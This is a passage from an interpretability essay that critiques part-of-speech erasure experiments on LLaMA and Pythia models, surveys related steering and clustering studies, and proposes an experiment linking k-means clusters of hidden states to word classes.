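| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

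Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. Their result is convincing evidence that the models use it, but probably overstates how much. After the erasure, three of the Pythia models do worse than a method that ignores context. Losing only the knowledge of word classes shouldn't make a model that bad, so some of the damage must have another cause, perhaps that each layer receives vectors unlike those it received in training. The estimate also depends heavily on the procedure, since an older erasure method raised the score for LLaMA 7B to 3.24 instead of 1.73.

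The random control is weak too. Deleting $r$ random directions out of $d$ removes a share $r/d$ of the variance on average. For 17 directions, that is about 2% in Pythia 160M, which has 768 coordinates, and 0.4% in LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096. Differences between tags may account for much more of the variance. A stronger control would run LEACE on tags swapped at random between words of similar frequency, as in the earlier control for clusters. If that did nearly as much damage as removing the real tags, the damage would come mainly from losing information about particular words.

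*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) adds a check for whether erasure removes more than its target. It erased grammatical relations from translation models, then tested whether a linear classifier could still translate individual words from the hidden states. The classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, so most information about the words remained. Nobody seems to have repeated the part-of-speech experiment on a recent decoder with checks like these.

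Other recent work supports the view that models use some grammatical distinctions. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changed the tense and aspect of generated text by adding directions found with labels. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to testing unlabelled clusters. One of its clusters of sparse autoencoder features resembles grammatical person, and steering the model along it partly worked as expected, with an accuracy of 0.67 towards the third person and 0.43 towards the first. However, this was the only cluster in the study for which steering and prediction agreed, and person is a distinction within a word class rather than between word classes.

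*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead grouped tokens by how the model processes them. The study varied the weights of Pythia-14M slightly and measured how each attention head's behaviour changed together with the error on a given token. Clustering these responses gave 510 groups, including prepositions and sentence boundaries. These clusters are more closely linked to the model's computation than clusters of hidden states are, but the study didn't test how removing them affects predictions. Many also contain a single token, such as the left bracket in function calls.

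### Connecting the clusters to the predictions

Amnesic probing and concept scrubbing use labels to find what they delete. They support the claim that models use part-of-speech information, but not that they use the groups k-means draws. If clusters and tags divided the tokens identically, erasing one would erase the other. With a purity of 72%, they are different divisions, and the model could rely on the differences between tags that the clusters miss. (In Focus, the learned groups do affect attention, but only because the researchers built them into the model.)

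An experiment on one decoder could connect the two. It would need hand-tagged text, with one half for fitting and the other for testing:

1. Cluster the hidden states with plain k-means, then use LEACE to erase the tags and cluster again. If the clusters barely change, they never depended much on word class, however pure they were.
2. Starting again from the original states, erase cluster membership instead, by giving LEACE the cluster numbers as labels. Measure the damage to prediction and test whether a probe can still read the tags.
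3. Erase the tags as well. If this adds little damage, the clusters already captured the class information that the model uses. If it adds nearly as much as erasing the tags alone, they missed it.

The first step has precedent. When *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to erase labels such as a document's source or language, the clusters that had matched those labels merged into one.

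The second step needs a strict control. K-means chooses groups that account for as much variance as possible, so erasing them would probably hurt any model. A fair comparison would remove the same total variance by deleting the directions of greatest variance. Undamaged predictions would also need careful interpretation, because models can hold the same information in several places. Cho and colleagues found that, with one family of sparse autoencoders, a token usually returned to near its former rank after they deleted its feature.

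The experiment should also move hidden states between clusters, because erasure would not show whether the model uses a cluster as a category. Houghton and colleagues' 78 words that can be nouns or verbs would suit this test. A researcher would take the hidden state of "walk" used as a noun, subtract the centroid of a noun-dominated cluster and add that of a verb-dominated one, then measure whether the model's predictions shift towards words that follow "walk" as a verb. The controls would be moves of the same length in random directions and between two noun clusters, plus a move from the noun mean to the verb mean, both computed from labels.

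The result should be an average over many words, because the same move can bring one word closer to its real verb state and take another further away. In the earlier invented example, the move from the noun mean to the verb mean is (0, −2). It reduces the distance for "walk" from 4.5 to 2.8 but increases it for "play" from 2.0 to 2.8.

If the first reading is right, moving a hidden state between plain k-means centroids should work about as well as moving it between labelled means. If the second is right, moving it between centroids should work well only after a transformation has made the classes stand out. If the third is right, the move should mostly shift the model's predictions towards whatever follows the particular words in the target cluster, whether or not the same continuations could follow "walk".
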